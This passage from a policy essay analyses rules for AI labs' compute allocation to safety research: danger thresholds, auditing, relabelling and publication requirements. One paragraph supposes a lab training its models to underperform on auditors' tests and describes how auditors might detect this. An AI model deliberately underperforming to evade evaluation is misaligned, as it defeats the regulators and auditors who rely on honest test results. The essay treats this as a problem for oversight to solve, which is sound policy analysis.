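The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, prefers to prepare now and intervene only if the danger becomes clearer. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose specifying in advance when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a lab crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. Those resources could go toward making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster.

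Their plan could therefore free compute for customers as well as for safety, and it sets no fixed share for either. They aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they want any measure to impose little burden if the risks turn out to be small. A threshold meets that condition better than a permanent minimum because a lab that never crosses it doesn't have to reallocate any compute. Sceptics who expect slow progress have less reason to object to a threshold.

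A threshold could trigger the spending too late. In Gan's model, safety research is most worthwhile in the first year of the takeoff, when little danger has appeared, so a threshold that a lab crossed only in month 12 would miss that period. A lower threshold would bring the spending forward but also make the government more likely to intervene unnecessarily. Fist and colleagues favour preparing before anyone crosses the threshold, and say their plan would be impossible to carry out otherwise.

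Incentives would also have to be large. Anthropic kept most of its compute for purposes other than serving customers, even though customers were paying an average of $6.84 for each dollar of compute that served them. A small subsidy or tax is unlikely to change how a company divides its compute if it already gives up that much revenue for research.

### Counting chips and classifying work

Each of these rules needs someone to check what a lab does. Total compute is easier to check, because chips sit in large buildings that use a lot of power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests requiring data centres to report how they are used. Cloud companies can also tell whether a job is training a model or running one, according to research that Gan cites.

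But labs also run models to generate training data and during reinforcement learning, so running a model doesn't prove that a lab is serving customers. A lab could make data generation count as customer use by paying another company to generate the data and send it back. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. The second ban would also restrict safety work, such as OpenAI's use of customers' prompts to train InstructGPT.

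Safety research is much harder to identify, since one project can serve both safety and capability. Suppose a lab has 100 research chips, with six on safety, and the government requires 25. The lab could take 19 chips' worth of work on making its agents more reliable, relabel it as safety research, and report full compliance without moving any chips. If it actually moved 19 chips to safety, capability research would drop from 94 chips to 75 and, by Gan's equation, slow by about 11 percent.

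Auditors could test the lab's models to see whether progress had slowed, as the AI Futures Project recommends. But a difference of 11 percent would be hard to detect because the gaps between new models are already irregular. A lab might also train its models to underperform on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and having AI review the lab's research for signs of this.

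| Rule | What someone must check | How a lab might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share for customers | Whether outsiders really use the chips | Buy back data that outsiders generate |
| Minimum share for published safety research | Whether the lab has published the work | Hide useful results behind exceptions |
| Danger threshold with incentives | Whether the lab has crossed it and what it then moved | Underperform on tests or relabel research |
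| Ceiling on monthly risk | Whether the assessors' estimates are sound | Press the assessors for lower numbers |

### Publication as a substitute for classification

Dean and Larsen would discourage relabelling by counting any work that improves capability as capability research. Someone still has to decide which work improves capability, and the lab knows far more about that than its regulator. The AI Futures Project would try to avoid that decision by making labs publish the results and code from their minimum safety share. A lab that used this compute for capability research would be funding work that benefits its competitors. Auditors would mainly need to check that the lab had published the work, which is simpler than judging its purpose.

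A lab wouldn't want to publish experiments on its newest training methods, because rivals could read them. Its researchers might study older or simpler models instead, and their results may not carry over to the newest ones. The AI Futures Project would allow approved exceptions to publication, for example for code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for more. A lab could use these exceptions to hide useful results, so the auditors would see the full records and make sure that any progress on capabilities became public.

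The rule would probably favour alignment research over monitoring and security, because a company can publish an experiment on honesty but can hardly publish its customers' traffic or the details of its defences. Much of what labs added to safety in 2026 might therefore not count towards the minimum.

Gan's simulations suggest that it's worth finding out how much safety research improves capability. He tested 13 assumptions about how safety research works and had the regulator choose fixed shares without knowing which was true. Knowing the truth would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points at the main budget where safety work didn't improve capability, but could have lowered it by as much as 5.9 points where it did. In those cases, customers lose less from safety spending than the regulator thinks, because it also brings better models sooner, so the regulator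 sets safety's share too low.

Technical tools can help with part of the checking. The AI Futures Project mentions secure chips that certify which program they ran, and mathematical proofs that confirm a lab did a computation without revealing the computation's contents. These could stop a lab from lying about where a job ran. They can't show what the lab's researchers learned from the job or how they will use it, so a regulator would still need auditors inside the company and protection for employees who report cheating.

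Labs don't yet keep the records those auditors would need. In a filing quoted by Gan, Anthropic said it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its 6 percent figure relied on best-effort labels.

Current American policy wouldn't produce such records either. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't set an amount of compute for safety. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require labs to describe how they review the risks of internal use, send the government confidential summaries of those risks, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. None of those duties, as Fist and colleagues describe them, would show how a lab divides its chips.

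The AI Futures Project wants government and labs to test a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent before relying on one. It would start at about 5 percent, which is low enough to be acceptable even if labs effectively spent all of it on capabilities. It would raise the minimum only if the published work advanced safety without advancing capability too much. Even if the trial failed, auditors would have labelled records of what labs had claimed as safety research.
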